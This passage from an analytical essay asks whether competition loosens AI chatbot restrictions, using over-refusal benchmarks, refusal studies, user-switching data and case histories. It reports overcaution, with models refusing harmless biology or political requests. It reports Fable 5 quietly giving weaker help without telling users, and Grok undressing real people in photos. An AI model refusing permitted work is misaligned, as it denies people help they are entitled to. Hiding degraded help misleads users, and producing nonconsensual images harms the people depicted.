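The need to hire could push companies to protect people whom no customer would pay to protect, because researchers can turn down jobs at companies that endanger others. But candidates can only react to practices they know about, and they have little influence if the company can easily hire someone else. In the same essay, Amodei proposes supplementing these pressures with legislation that would require risk assessments and outside audits and limit the speed of frontier development.

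## The case that most loosening corrects excessive caution

A third view is that most loosening corrects mistakes, whereas both arguments so far assume that a restriction protects someone. When researchers asked Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 where to buy a can of coke, it refused, saying the question contained "a harmful and illegal request", although the refusal protected nobody. On this view, early restrictions were crude, developers have since learned to draw them more precisely, and users get a better product without harm to anyone else.

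If loosening mostly corrects excessive caution, newer models should refuse fewer harmless requests without helping with harmful ones more often. If competition is instead eroding real protection, help with harmful requests should rise as refusals of harmless ones fall.

### Harmless questions that look harmful

The coke question comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test for over-refusal. The test has 250 harmless questions, in ten groups of 25, that each resemble an unsafe one. Some contain a word with two meanings, and others use a figure of speech ("How do I make my wife explode with laughter?") or ask about violence in a video game. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these, so Röttger and colleagues lightly edited them to make 200 questions that a model should refuse. For example, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". They then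 read each response themselves and recorded whether it was an answer, a full refusal or a partial refusal.

Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions with the standing instructions that Meta originally supplied, and 14% without them. Meta withdrew the instructions after criticism that included an early version of this research. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the harmless questions (6.4%), and 13 of those asked for private details of fictional characters. It refused all but one of the 200 unsafe questions, so on this test Llama 2's much greater caution could have prevented at most one more unsafe answer than GPT-4's did.

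False refusals have since become rarer in many general-purpose models. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested models instructed to answer as a member of a particular social group. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused far fewer harmless requests than older ones, though Google's Gemma models got worse, and one Gemma 2 model refused 13% in one task. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) used newly generated questions because models may have seen the older public ones during training. Ten of the 14 models in its main comparison answered more than 90% of the harmless questions. Claude 3.5, one of the older models, answered the fewest, at 68%.

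Over-refusal remains common in specialist subjects, and it can still get worse. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested three successive versions of Claude Opus on the same 141 biology prompts. The first two behaved almost identically, but the third, Opus 4.7, refused 76.6% of the benign prompts, up from 32.9%. The earlier versions had already refused all of the dual-use prompts in the test, so the extra refusals did not block any more of them.

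A low average refusal rate can hide excessive caution in particular areas. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions, and on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, it refused about 35% of tasks. Anthropic says the classifier in its successor, Fable 5.1, makes fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch.

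### ChatGPT's orange boxes

In February 2025 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a commitment to "intellectual freedom", meaning that people should be able to explore, debate and create with AI "without arbitrary restrictions". Models could discuss any idea as long as they weren't causing significant harm, and OpenAI wanted them to answer politically or culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully. They were still supposed to refuse to give detailed bomb-making instructions or violate privacy. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* highlighted a sample answer to "Do Black lives matter?", in which the model says yes and explains that the phrase is also a civil rights slogan.

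OpenAI reported that its models followed the new document much better than its best system from May 2024 did. This result measures how well the models obey the rules, but it doesn't show whether the new rules allow more harm.

In the same week, OpenAI removed the orange boxes that told ChatGPT users their request might break its rules. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said the company had got rid of many unnecessary warnings, according to Diario Digital's *OpenAI elimina advertencias naranjas en ChatGPT para mayor libertad* (2025). Removing the boxes doesn't change the model's answers, so this looks like a harmless improvement unless the boxes were deterring people with bad intentions.

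### Pictures of public figures

OpenAI went further in March 2025, when it added a new image generator to ChatGPT. In *Introducing 4o image generation*, Willison called its policy on public figures much more permissive than the one for DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier image model. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images* reported that users could now imitate the style of studios such as Studio Ghibli, though restrictions on copying individual living artists remained.

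Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, published the reasons that week in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). She described a shift from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to rules that target real-world harm. Jang argued that broad bans feel safest to the people who write them because they easily picture the worst case and undervalue the everyday uses that a ban prevents.

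Jang gave several examples. Without clear guidelines, the model had refused to make a person in a picture look heavier or to make their eyes look more Asian, which implied that these features were offensive. OpenAI decided not to ban swastikas and other hate symbols completely, because they also appear in educational and cultural material. For public figures, it created a list that anyone could join to stop the model from depicting them, so that its staff wouldn't have to judge who was important enough to protect. It chose tighter rules for people under 18.

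The March policy corrected mistakes but also reduced protection. Refusing to make someone look heavier was a mistake, and fixing it harmed no one. The opt-out list, however, protects only people who hear about it and act. UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, warned that a more powerful and less censored tool would worsen fears about deepfakes, and observed that politicians seemed not to have opted out or not to know that they could. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) also acknowledged that the generator brought new risks.

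Later figures don't establish how much harm followed the 2025 loosening. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. One of the two new models showed the user an unsafe image 1.09% of the time, compared with 1.64% for the previous version, but the difference was not statistically significant. The card has no figure for false refusals, and its baseline dates from after the loosening.

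### From refusing to answering in part

The best evidence for the correction view comes from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI had trained earlier models to judge whether a request was acceptable, then either answer it fully or refuse outright. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked o3, one of those earlier models, the same question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, once bluntly and once in technical language. o3 refused the blunt version and fully answered the technical one. GPT-5 withheld the requested figures even when the question was technical, but it pointed to safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

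OpenAI calls this approach safe completion. In the later stage of training, each answer to a safety-related prompt earns a reward:

*reward* = *helpfulness* × *safety*

The helpfulness and safety scores both run from 0 to 1. A full but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A safe overview might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview.

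OpenAI also changed the rule behind the safety score. Its policy on wrongdoing used to depend on whether the user wanted advice or instructions, but now depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad description of well-known methods. It should still refuse if the user states a wish to hurt someone.

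Yuan and colleagues tested the change on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose and by 10 points on malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

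GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained with safe completion was safer on ambiguous prompts, about as safe on malicious ones, and more helpful overall. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less serious.

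Automated graders produced these scores by applying OpenAI's own content policy, which is a weakness because the company had just relaxed part of it. But outside reviewers who had not seen the policy reached a similar result. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%.

Partial answers have not made refusals obsolete. *UniSAFE* (2026) found that GPT-5 avoided harmful images more reliably than Gemini 2.5, mostly because it refused.

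### Which leaders chatbots will criticise

Some refusals protect people whom a safety rule shouldn't protect. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online speech, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. The requests covered five places that enforce laws against such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models refused 34% of requests about the first group and 14% about the second.

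Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all five flyers the researchers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or Xi Jinping. Some of its refusals included the claim that it would not make such material about any political leader. Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% of requests about the permissive places and 30% of those about the restrictive ones, sometimes citing Thailand's law against insulting the monarch. The researchers sent every request from an internet address in Australia, where Thai law does not apply.

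These refusals might protect protesters. Claude Opus 4.1 warned that a flyer could put individuals at risk, and that is a reasonable worry for someone in Bangkok. But a model that has no information about where its user lives can't determine whether the worry applies, and the refusal spares the ruler some criticism either way. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the flyers or limericks. The ten models together refused over 90% of requests for violent content about both groups of countries, so most could apparently distinguish criticism from a call for violence.

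The Board could not determine why the models behaved this way, and it warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable. Companies may have trained the models to avoid trouble, or the models may have absorbed the pattern from their training data. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a separate study in *Nature* that makes the second explanation plausible. In that study, ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that the answer depends on the definition. If nobody chose these refusals, they are accidents of training rather than capability restrictions, and removing them gives up no deliberate protection.

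### Did harmful answers increase?

Deniz and colleagues tested both parts of the prediction. They based their harmful prompts on documented incidents and their harmless ones on Wikipedia articles, and had another model judge the answers.

| Change of model | Harmless questions answered | Harmful prompts handled safely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 to Claude 4.5 | 67.8% to 96.8% | 99.3% to 93.2% |
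| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 96.1% to 92.8% | 68.0% to 96.9% |

Between versions 3.5 and 4.5, Claude changed as the erosion view predicts. It refused far fewer harmless questions, but its rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.7% to 6.8%. Whether that was a bad trade depends on how common and how serious the harmful requests are. If 10 out of 1,000 such questions were harmful, Claude 4.5 would answer about 287 more harmless questions than Claude 3.5 and mishandle 0.6 more harmful ones. Most people would accept that if the harmful requests were for insults, but not if they were for help with a pathogen.

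GPT-5 was much safer than GPT-4o and slightly more likely to refuse harmless questions, a result that fits neither view. It supports OpenAI's claim about safety better than its claim about helpfulness. However, the two models scored about the same on an older, fixed set of safety tests. Models can also resist individual prompts more easily than the persistent attacks in the McGill audit, which often succeeded against ChatGPT.

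A yes-or-no label can also misrepresent a partial answer. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) found that an automated grader labeled Claude models as complying with harmful requests when they had directed the user to support services. Deniz and colleagues had people check 200 items of each kind and found high agreement, so this problem probably doesn't explain changes as large as those in the table.

Their results for other models show why a low rate of false refusals proves little by itself. Gemini 3 answered every harmless question but handled only 55.5% of the harmful prompts safely. A company can reduce false refusals by teaching its model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or just by making it refuse fewer requests of every kind, and testing only harmless questions can't show which it did.

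Other comparisons are just as mixed. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), false refusals rose from 6.6% to 8.6% between two generations of small Llama models, while harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused far less often than their predecessors, but it gave every refusal the lowest harm rating, so a model that refuses less can appear more harmful even if its answers are mild. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes two model families that refused to rate the reliability of ethnonationalist pseudo-science and largely stopped refusing in the next release. That looks like erosion, though the protection was already inconsistent in one of the models, which had refused through one interface and given a score through another.

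### Political pressure

Even if the loosening in early 2025 was a real correction, politics could have prompted it as easily as competition. OpenAI published its new Model Spec about three weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. *Model Specs*, an article on the German technology site heise, linked the change to Silicon Valley's efforts to get close to Trump and noted that Meta had also promised to allow freer speech. The change fits this explanation, since OpenAI relaxed its approach to political and cultural questions but kept the ban on bomb-making instructions. It also fits competition from xAI's Grok, which heise described as having virtually no guardrails.

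The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested that xAI's looser rules might have put pressure on OpenAI's image policy too. Jang's explanation did not mention rivals or the government. Politics is less likely to have caused safe completion, which mainly changed how GPT-5 handles subjects such as biology, hacking and theft.

The political pressure has continued. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. A rule like that would apply to every AI company selling in the United States at once. If several of them then loosened their political refusals in the same month, they would seem to be copying each other even if each was only responding to the regulator.

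## Do users leave products that refuse them?

If competition weakens restrictions, users who are refused should be moving to products that don't refuse them. If competition produces a race to the top, those users should stay, or even prefer the stricter product. If most loosening corrects excessive caution, users should object mainly when a model refuses something harmless.

Users can show that they dislike refusals by telling a researcher, by picking the other answer when shown a refusal and an alternative, or by cancelling and joining a rival. The company loses a customer only in the last case, which outsiders can rarely observe.

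### Two answers side by side

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which sorted all the answers and was right about 88% of the time in testing. Its categories included ethical refusals, where the model declines a request as unsafe, illegal or inappropriate, and technical refusals, where the model declines because it can't do the task, such as looking up today's gold price.

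| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

When the other model gave an ordinary answer, ethical refusals won 4% of the time and technical refusals won 13%. After Pasch adjusted for which models were competing and for features of their answers, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal lowered it by 21. The adjusted penalty for ethical refusals is larger than the gap in the table, probably because two models often refuse the same prompt and the visitor calls it a tie.

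Neither kind of refusal gives users what they wanted, so the extra penalty suggests that they also resent hearing that their request was improper. But a model that tries to quote today's gold price without access to it will probably answer badly, which makes a technical refusal look better by comparison.

The results partly support the view that users object to excessive caution. OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags potentially harmful text, flagged only 30% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals. Many of the others were things like light-hearted jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Visitors were a little more forgiving when the request looked harmful, with refusals winning 11% of comparisons on flagged prompts and 7% on unflagged ones. Even on flagged prompts, refusals lost 43% of comparisons, and most of the rest were ties.

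When one chatbot refuses on Chatbot Arena, the visitor can see what the other one answered and easily choose it. A subscriber who gets a refusal sees no alternative, and has to find another product and perhaps pay for it. Arena visitors also chose to spend time testing chatbots, so they may not be typical users. The study is good evidence that people dislike refusals, but it doesn't show how many would leave a product over one.

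### Softer ways to decline

A company may be able to make refusals less annoying without answering more requests. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher. Answers that gave an ethical warning but still attempted the task had an adjusted penalty of only 7 points.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the wording of chatbot answers in an experiment with 480 participants, who each read eight prewritten answers. The researchers gave participants a motive for each question. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people. The answers ranged from a flat refusal to full help, and participants rated their frustration, their satisfaction and how likely they were to use the chatbot again.

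Participants liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Their second choice was partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but leaves out the usable details without saying so. Partial compliance cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Openly declining and then offering something related did less well.

Partial compliance may have scored well because participants didn't realise what was missing. They rated each answer immediately and never had to use it. Anthropic also gave users weaker help with AI research in Fable 5 without telling them, and had to apologise within two days. Hiding a restriction may spare users many small annoyances, but it risks a much larger loss of trust if they find out.

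*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found few apologies or other softening phrases in the refusals it examined. Of these refusals, 70% gave ethical reasons and 23% gave no reason. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons 92% of the time, and GPT-4o gave no reason 92% of the time. Developers could therefore make refusals less irritating before considering whether to drop them.

### Whether users write again

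Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, comes closer to measuring what users do after a refusal. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev used this as a natural experiment, comparing how often users wrote again after a refusal with how often they did after an answer. The analysis covered only prompts with some sign of risk, drawn from two large public collections of chat logs.

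Kireyev obtained precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a group of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would continue by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop, 17.4 points, was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The drop was 13.4 points for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version.

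Wording seems to matter here too. For the November version, short refusals cost 16.6 points and long ones 9.6.

Simple comparisons can greatly exaggerate how much refusals drive users away. Users of Koala, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. When Kireyev compared similar prompts, the gap fell to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant. People who send risky prompts often stop early whatever the model replies. A manager who looks only at raw usage logs could therefore wrongly blame refusals for lost users and loosen a restriction for little gain.

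Continuing after a refusal isn't always a good sign either. In one group of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the messages that users wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Users who close a chat after a refusal may also return an hour later with a different question, but Kireyev's data don't track accounts over time, so they can't show how many do. Kireyev also warns against applying the figures to consumer products, because the logs come from research-oriented sites that attract enthusiasts and testers.

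Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of the answers in Pasch's data, and Kireyev estimated a drop of 7.6 points per refusal for GPT-4o in general traffic. If both figures applied to the same product, a rough calculation suggests that about two conversations in 1,000 would end early because of a refusal. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers, about four in 100,000 would.

An average like this obscures the effect on people who get refusals every day. A biologist using Fable 5 at its launch would have had a much stronger reason to leave than someone who asks for recipes and gets one odd refusal a year.

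### Taking one question elsewhere

Users can get around a chatbot's refusals without abandoning it. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of a small, technically minded sample, only 17.6% of respondents used a single chatbot. Most could take a refused question to another product and keep using the first for everything else.

How much a company loses when a refused user takes a question elsewhere depends on how it charges. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee still pays the same amount, and the company saves the computing cost of answering the question. A company that charges by usage loses a sale, and one that relies on advertising loses a chance to show an ad. Refusals should therefore put more commercial pressure on products that earn money from each message.

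In the same survey, 14 of 45 Claude users said they had switched to it from another chatbot, compared with 12 of 139 ChatGPT users. Most switchers had come from ChatGPT. This movement favours Claude, which resisted attacks better in the McGill audit, but the numbers are tiny. ChatGPT is also where most people start, so it would lose the most switchers even if refusals played no part.

*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) uses comparisons from the same Arena website to model how refusals affect market shares. Proprietary models refused more often than open ones but still held larger shares because their answers were better. Lower-quality open models competed effectively for risky prompts. The paper's model predicts that proprietary companies could gain share if every developer had to follow the same refusal policy, because weaker rivals would lose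 the prompts on which they compete best.

This suggests a different payoff from the two-firm example, where a firm lost 30% of its profit if it was the only one to keep its limit. A strict company with a better product may lose mainly the risky requests. It then has less reason to loosen its limits to match a permissive rival, unless those requests are valuable or lead customers to move the rest of their work too.

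### Role-play on open models

Data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use models from many companies, show some sign of this split. *State of AI* (2026) analysed its traffic up to November 2025 in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Role-play, which includes interactive fiction and games, accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open models handled. Closed models' share of all role-play tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by late 2025.

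*State of AI* provides the strongest market evidence that users move towards fewer restrictions. It suggests that open models appeal to role-players partly because they have lighter content filters. But it doesn't measure refusals, and open models also attract users because they are cheaper and can be customised. Price matters a lot in role-play because a single user's conversation can be very long.

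Most role-play on OpenRouter isn't obviously content that companies forbid. Games made up nearly 60% of it and adult content 15.4%. A violent scene in a game might still trigger a refusal, so refusals could affect more than 15.4% of role-play. Closed models' falling share of role-play also doesn't prove that their users left. If role-play grew quickly and new users chose open models, closed models could have lost share while handling as much role-play as before.

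OpenRouter, which sells access to these models, produced the study with the venture capital firm a16z. OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately developers. When an app maker switches to a cheaper or less restricted model, the app's users may never know.

### Character.AI and its teenage users

Character.AI, an app for chatting with artificial characters, imposed a much blunter restriction. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company first limited them to two hours a day and planned to let them keep making videos and stories. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the decision to growing pressure from lawmakers and a series of lawsuits over harm to children, so competition doesn't explain it.

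Character.AI had a lot of traffic to lose. Its website received about 184 million visits a month, not counting the app, according to Jones in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. Chief executive Karandeep Anand told CNBC that only 10% of more than 20 million active users were under 18, according to a news report that MEXC reposted, which would be about two million people. Teenagers could have accounted for a larger share of conversations if they chatted more than adults, or if many had given a false age.

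A year later, Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* that the company needed a buyer by 17 December. The restriction may not be to blame, since monthly advertising sales had risen from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in 13 months, and computing took up 45% of costs. At a company losing this much money, some free users may cost more to serve than they bring in, so losing them would shrink its audience but could also reduce its losses.

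Even a sharp fall in teenage use would be weak evidence about refusals, because the company removed the feature these users came for. It would be more useful to know whether adults left over the new age checks and whether teenagers moved to other companion apps. Counts of active users by age before and after November 2025 would answer the first question, but the second would also require data from rival apps.

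### Grok stalls while Claude grows

International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) reported in December that growth had largely stalled for Grok, xAI's lightly restricted chatbot, while Gemini and Claude were gaining quickly on ChatGPT. If users strongly preferred permissive chatbots, Grok should have done well.

Claude had the strongest defences of the three products that Steel and colleagues tested through an API, yet its audience grew rapidly. Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, estimated that visits to Claude rose by 540% and that the share of new users still active after six months rose from 25% to 45% (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*). A chatbot can therefore grow despite strict refusals.

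The refusals probably didn't cause the growth either. Gemini also gained users, although it resisted attacks far less well than Claude in the audit. Google can promote Gemini to people who already use its search engine and phones, and Claude is popular for coding. The publicity around Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may also have helped Claude. Four companies are too few, and differ in too many other ways, to isolate the effect of refusals on market share.

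Market share estimates depend heavily on what they count. In June, Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) put ChatGPT's share below half, but EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gave it 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September. Estimates like these can differ because one counts people and another counts visits. Someone who opens ChatGPT 30 times a month and Gemini once counts as one user of each, but adds 30 sessions to ChatGPT's total and only one to Gemini's. Users who take only refused questions to a rival would therefore add little to its share of sessions, but would make it look much more popular in a count of users.

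### Programmers and business buyers

Developers who pay for coding help have often chosen Anthropic, the stricter company. *State of AI* reports that Anthropic received more than 60% of programming spending on OpenRouter for most of the period studied, though its share fell below 60% in mid-November 2025. Programming grew from about 11% of all tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the study. Programming and technology together made up over 80% of Claude's usage.

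This evidence comes from actual purchases, but ordinary coding rarely triggers a safety restriction. Security researchers' choices would be a better test, because they need help that safeguards often block. If they moved to a more permissive model while web developers stayed, refusals would explain the move much more convincingly than price or general quality.

*State of AI* also tracked whether users came back. Among people who first used Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, about 40% were still active in the fifth month, a much higher share than among users who started later. The study's explanation is that these models were the first to handle some valuable task, and that customers then built their systems around them. That would give a company some protection when it refuses an occasional request, because leaving would mean rebuilding a working system.

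Asking managers at large businesses whether safety matters reveals little, because few would say it doesn't. Contract records would reveal more if they showed which bidders a buyer rejected and why. A bank that turned down a cheaper, equally capable model because that model leaked account details would have paid extra for safety, but only its own safety.

### Following subscribers after a refusal

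AI companies could measure switching much better than outsiders can. Anthropic's August 2026 change to Fable 5's biology classifier offers a natural experiment, because it greatly reduced the number of biology questions that went to a weaker model. The company could compare cancellation rates before and after the change for subscribers who often ask about biology and similar subscribers who rarely do. If the rate fell more among the biology users, that would be good evidence that excessive caution had been driving customers away.

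Such a test is harder to run on dangerous requests because, as Kireyev points out, a company that randomly removed refusals would have to answer some prompts it has good reason to refuse. Kireyev's method avoids this by using existing variation, and a company could extend it by checking whether the same accounts were still active a month later. The company would also need to know where the lost customers went. Payment records from users who agreed to share them could distinguish people who joined a rival from those who stopped paying for a chatbot.

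## Do companies lift limits because rivals have?

A company may loosen a limit because it fears losing customers to a more permissive rival, even if few would leave. Figures on how many customers switch therefore can't show why a company made a particular decision. It is more useful to examine the company's stated reason, the order of events, the demand for what the limit blocked, and other possible explanations. These suggest that the role of rivals differed for limits on the length of Bing chats, on sexual content, and on what AI agents can do without approval.

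### Bing's five-turn limit

Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023 and at first did not limit the length of conversations. Prakash (2023) reported in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* that users were finding it moody within just over a week. It sometimes went off topic or gave rude replies, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

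On Friday 17 February Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft told users in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long chats could confuse the model. After five turns the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation. Microsoft also said that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The cap was crude because it stopped every chat at five turns to prevent trouble in much longer ones.

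Microsoft began to raise the limit four days later.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* gives the date of the first increase in Bing Chat's two limits, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) gives the date of the last. Both limits grew sixfold in 15 weeks.

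Microsoft did not mention rivals when it explained the increases. With the first, it thanked users for their feedback and said it intended to bring back longer chats responsibly. In March, Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023) quoted Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi as writing that engineers were making "steady progress with quality of experience". Mehdi gave no measurements, so outsiders couldn't check whether the chatbot had improved enough to justify each increase.

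The order of events gives only weak support to the idea that competition made Microsoft raise Bing's session limit. ChatGPT already allowed much longer conversations, and Bing users who hit the cap could go there. But Microsoft had already doubled the limit from five turns to ten before Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March. Microsoft doubled it again within ten days of Bard's opening. That might have been a response, although Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) reported that Microsoft had tested the increase before confirming it.

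Users wanted longer chats, and many complained on social media about the cap. Microsoft would have had a commercial reason to satisfy them even without a rival. Most likely, it imposed the cap as an emergency measure, always meant to lift it, and did so as it got the model under control. Competition may have mattered more at the launch, when Microsoft released the chatbot without a cap and learned from public use how it behaved in long conversations.

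### Erotica for verified adults

Elon Musk's company xAI was the first large AI developer to offer sexual content. In July 2025 it added animated companions to its Grok app, including a flirtatious anime character called Ani, and in August it released an image and video generator with a "Spicy" mode for sexual material.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in mid-October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules*, he said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to manage mental-health risks, and that new tools now let the company relax the rules in most cases. He also wanted to "treat adult users like adults". Anyone whose age OpenAI couldn't confirm would get the under-18 version.

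OpenAI planned to launch the feature in December but delayed it to the first quarter of 2026. In March it postponed the launch again. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* reported that OpenAI had more urgent upgrades to work on and needed more time to get the experience right. Later that month OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* reported that the feature still had no launch date and that the restrictions on erotic content still applied.

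In the first version of its Model Spec, in May 2024, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring whether it could responsibly allow sexual content in age-appropriate settings. This was long before xAI released its companions, so xAI can't have given OpenAI the idea. But xAI may have affected the timing, since Altman announced the change in October 2025, three months after the companions came out.

Altman also knew that such a feature could be good for business. In August 2025 he told the interviewer Cleo Abram that OpenAI had not yet put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT, and gave this as an example of putting the world's interests ahead of winning. He announced the erotica plan about two months later. The two statements don't contradict each other, because text erotica for verified adults is milder than an avatar designed to flirt. But they suggest that OpenAI had xAI's choices in mind.

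There is real demand for adult content, but it is hard to estimate how much. Even in role-play on OpenRouter, adult content was a minority. ChatGPT has a much broader audience, and most of its users may never have asked for erotica.

The main alternative explanation, and the one OpenAI gave, is better safeguards. But OpenAI did not roll out age prediction for ChatGPT until January 2026, three months after the announcement. The prospect of a better age check may have encouraged Altman to make the promise, but it was not yet in place when he made it.

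OpenAI's plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT is the most plausible case considered here of a company loosening a limit to follow a rival, but OpenAI then backed out. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, attributes the decision to objections from staff, investors and advisors. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes the same newspaper on the objections, which were that a sexual chatbot could encourage unhealthy attachments and expose minors to sexual content.

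The investors' opposition is the most surprising part, because investors usually gain when a product attracts more users. They presumably expected the feature to cost the company more than it earned, perhaps through lawsuits or damage to its reputation. Some of the commercial pressure here was apparently against loosening limits, whereas the simple erosion argument treats commercial pressure as a reason to loosen them.

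OpenAI gave a different explanation. TechSpot reported that the company wanted to refocus on other products, the same reason it had given for closing its video app Sora that week. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) added that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. These explanations are compatible, since a company that is cutting projects will naturally drop a controversial one first.

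### Grok and photographs of real people

xAI loosened its limits further than OpenAI had ever proposed to. In late December 2025, users of X, the social network that xAI owns, began replying to other people's photographs with requests for Grok to undress the people in them or put them in bikinis. Grok often complied and posted the results in public. The victims were mostly women, and some were children.

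xAI's first response was to restrict access. On 9 January 2026 it limited Grok's image generation in public replies on X to paying subscribers. That made users easier to identify, but it also meant that people could still get the images by paying. The British government objected that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one of xAI on 14 January. The same day, X said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

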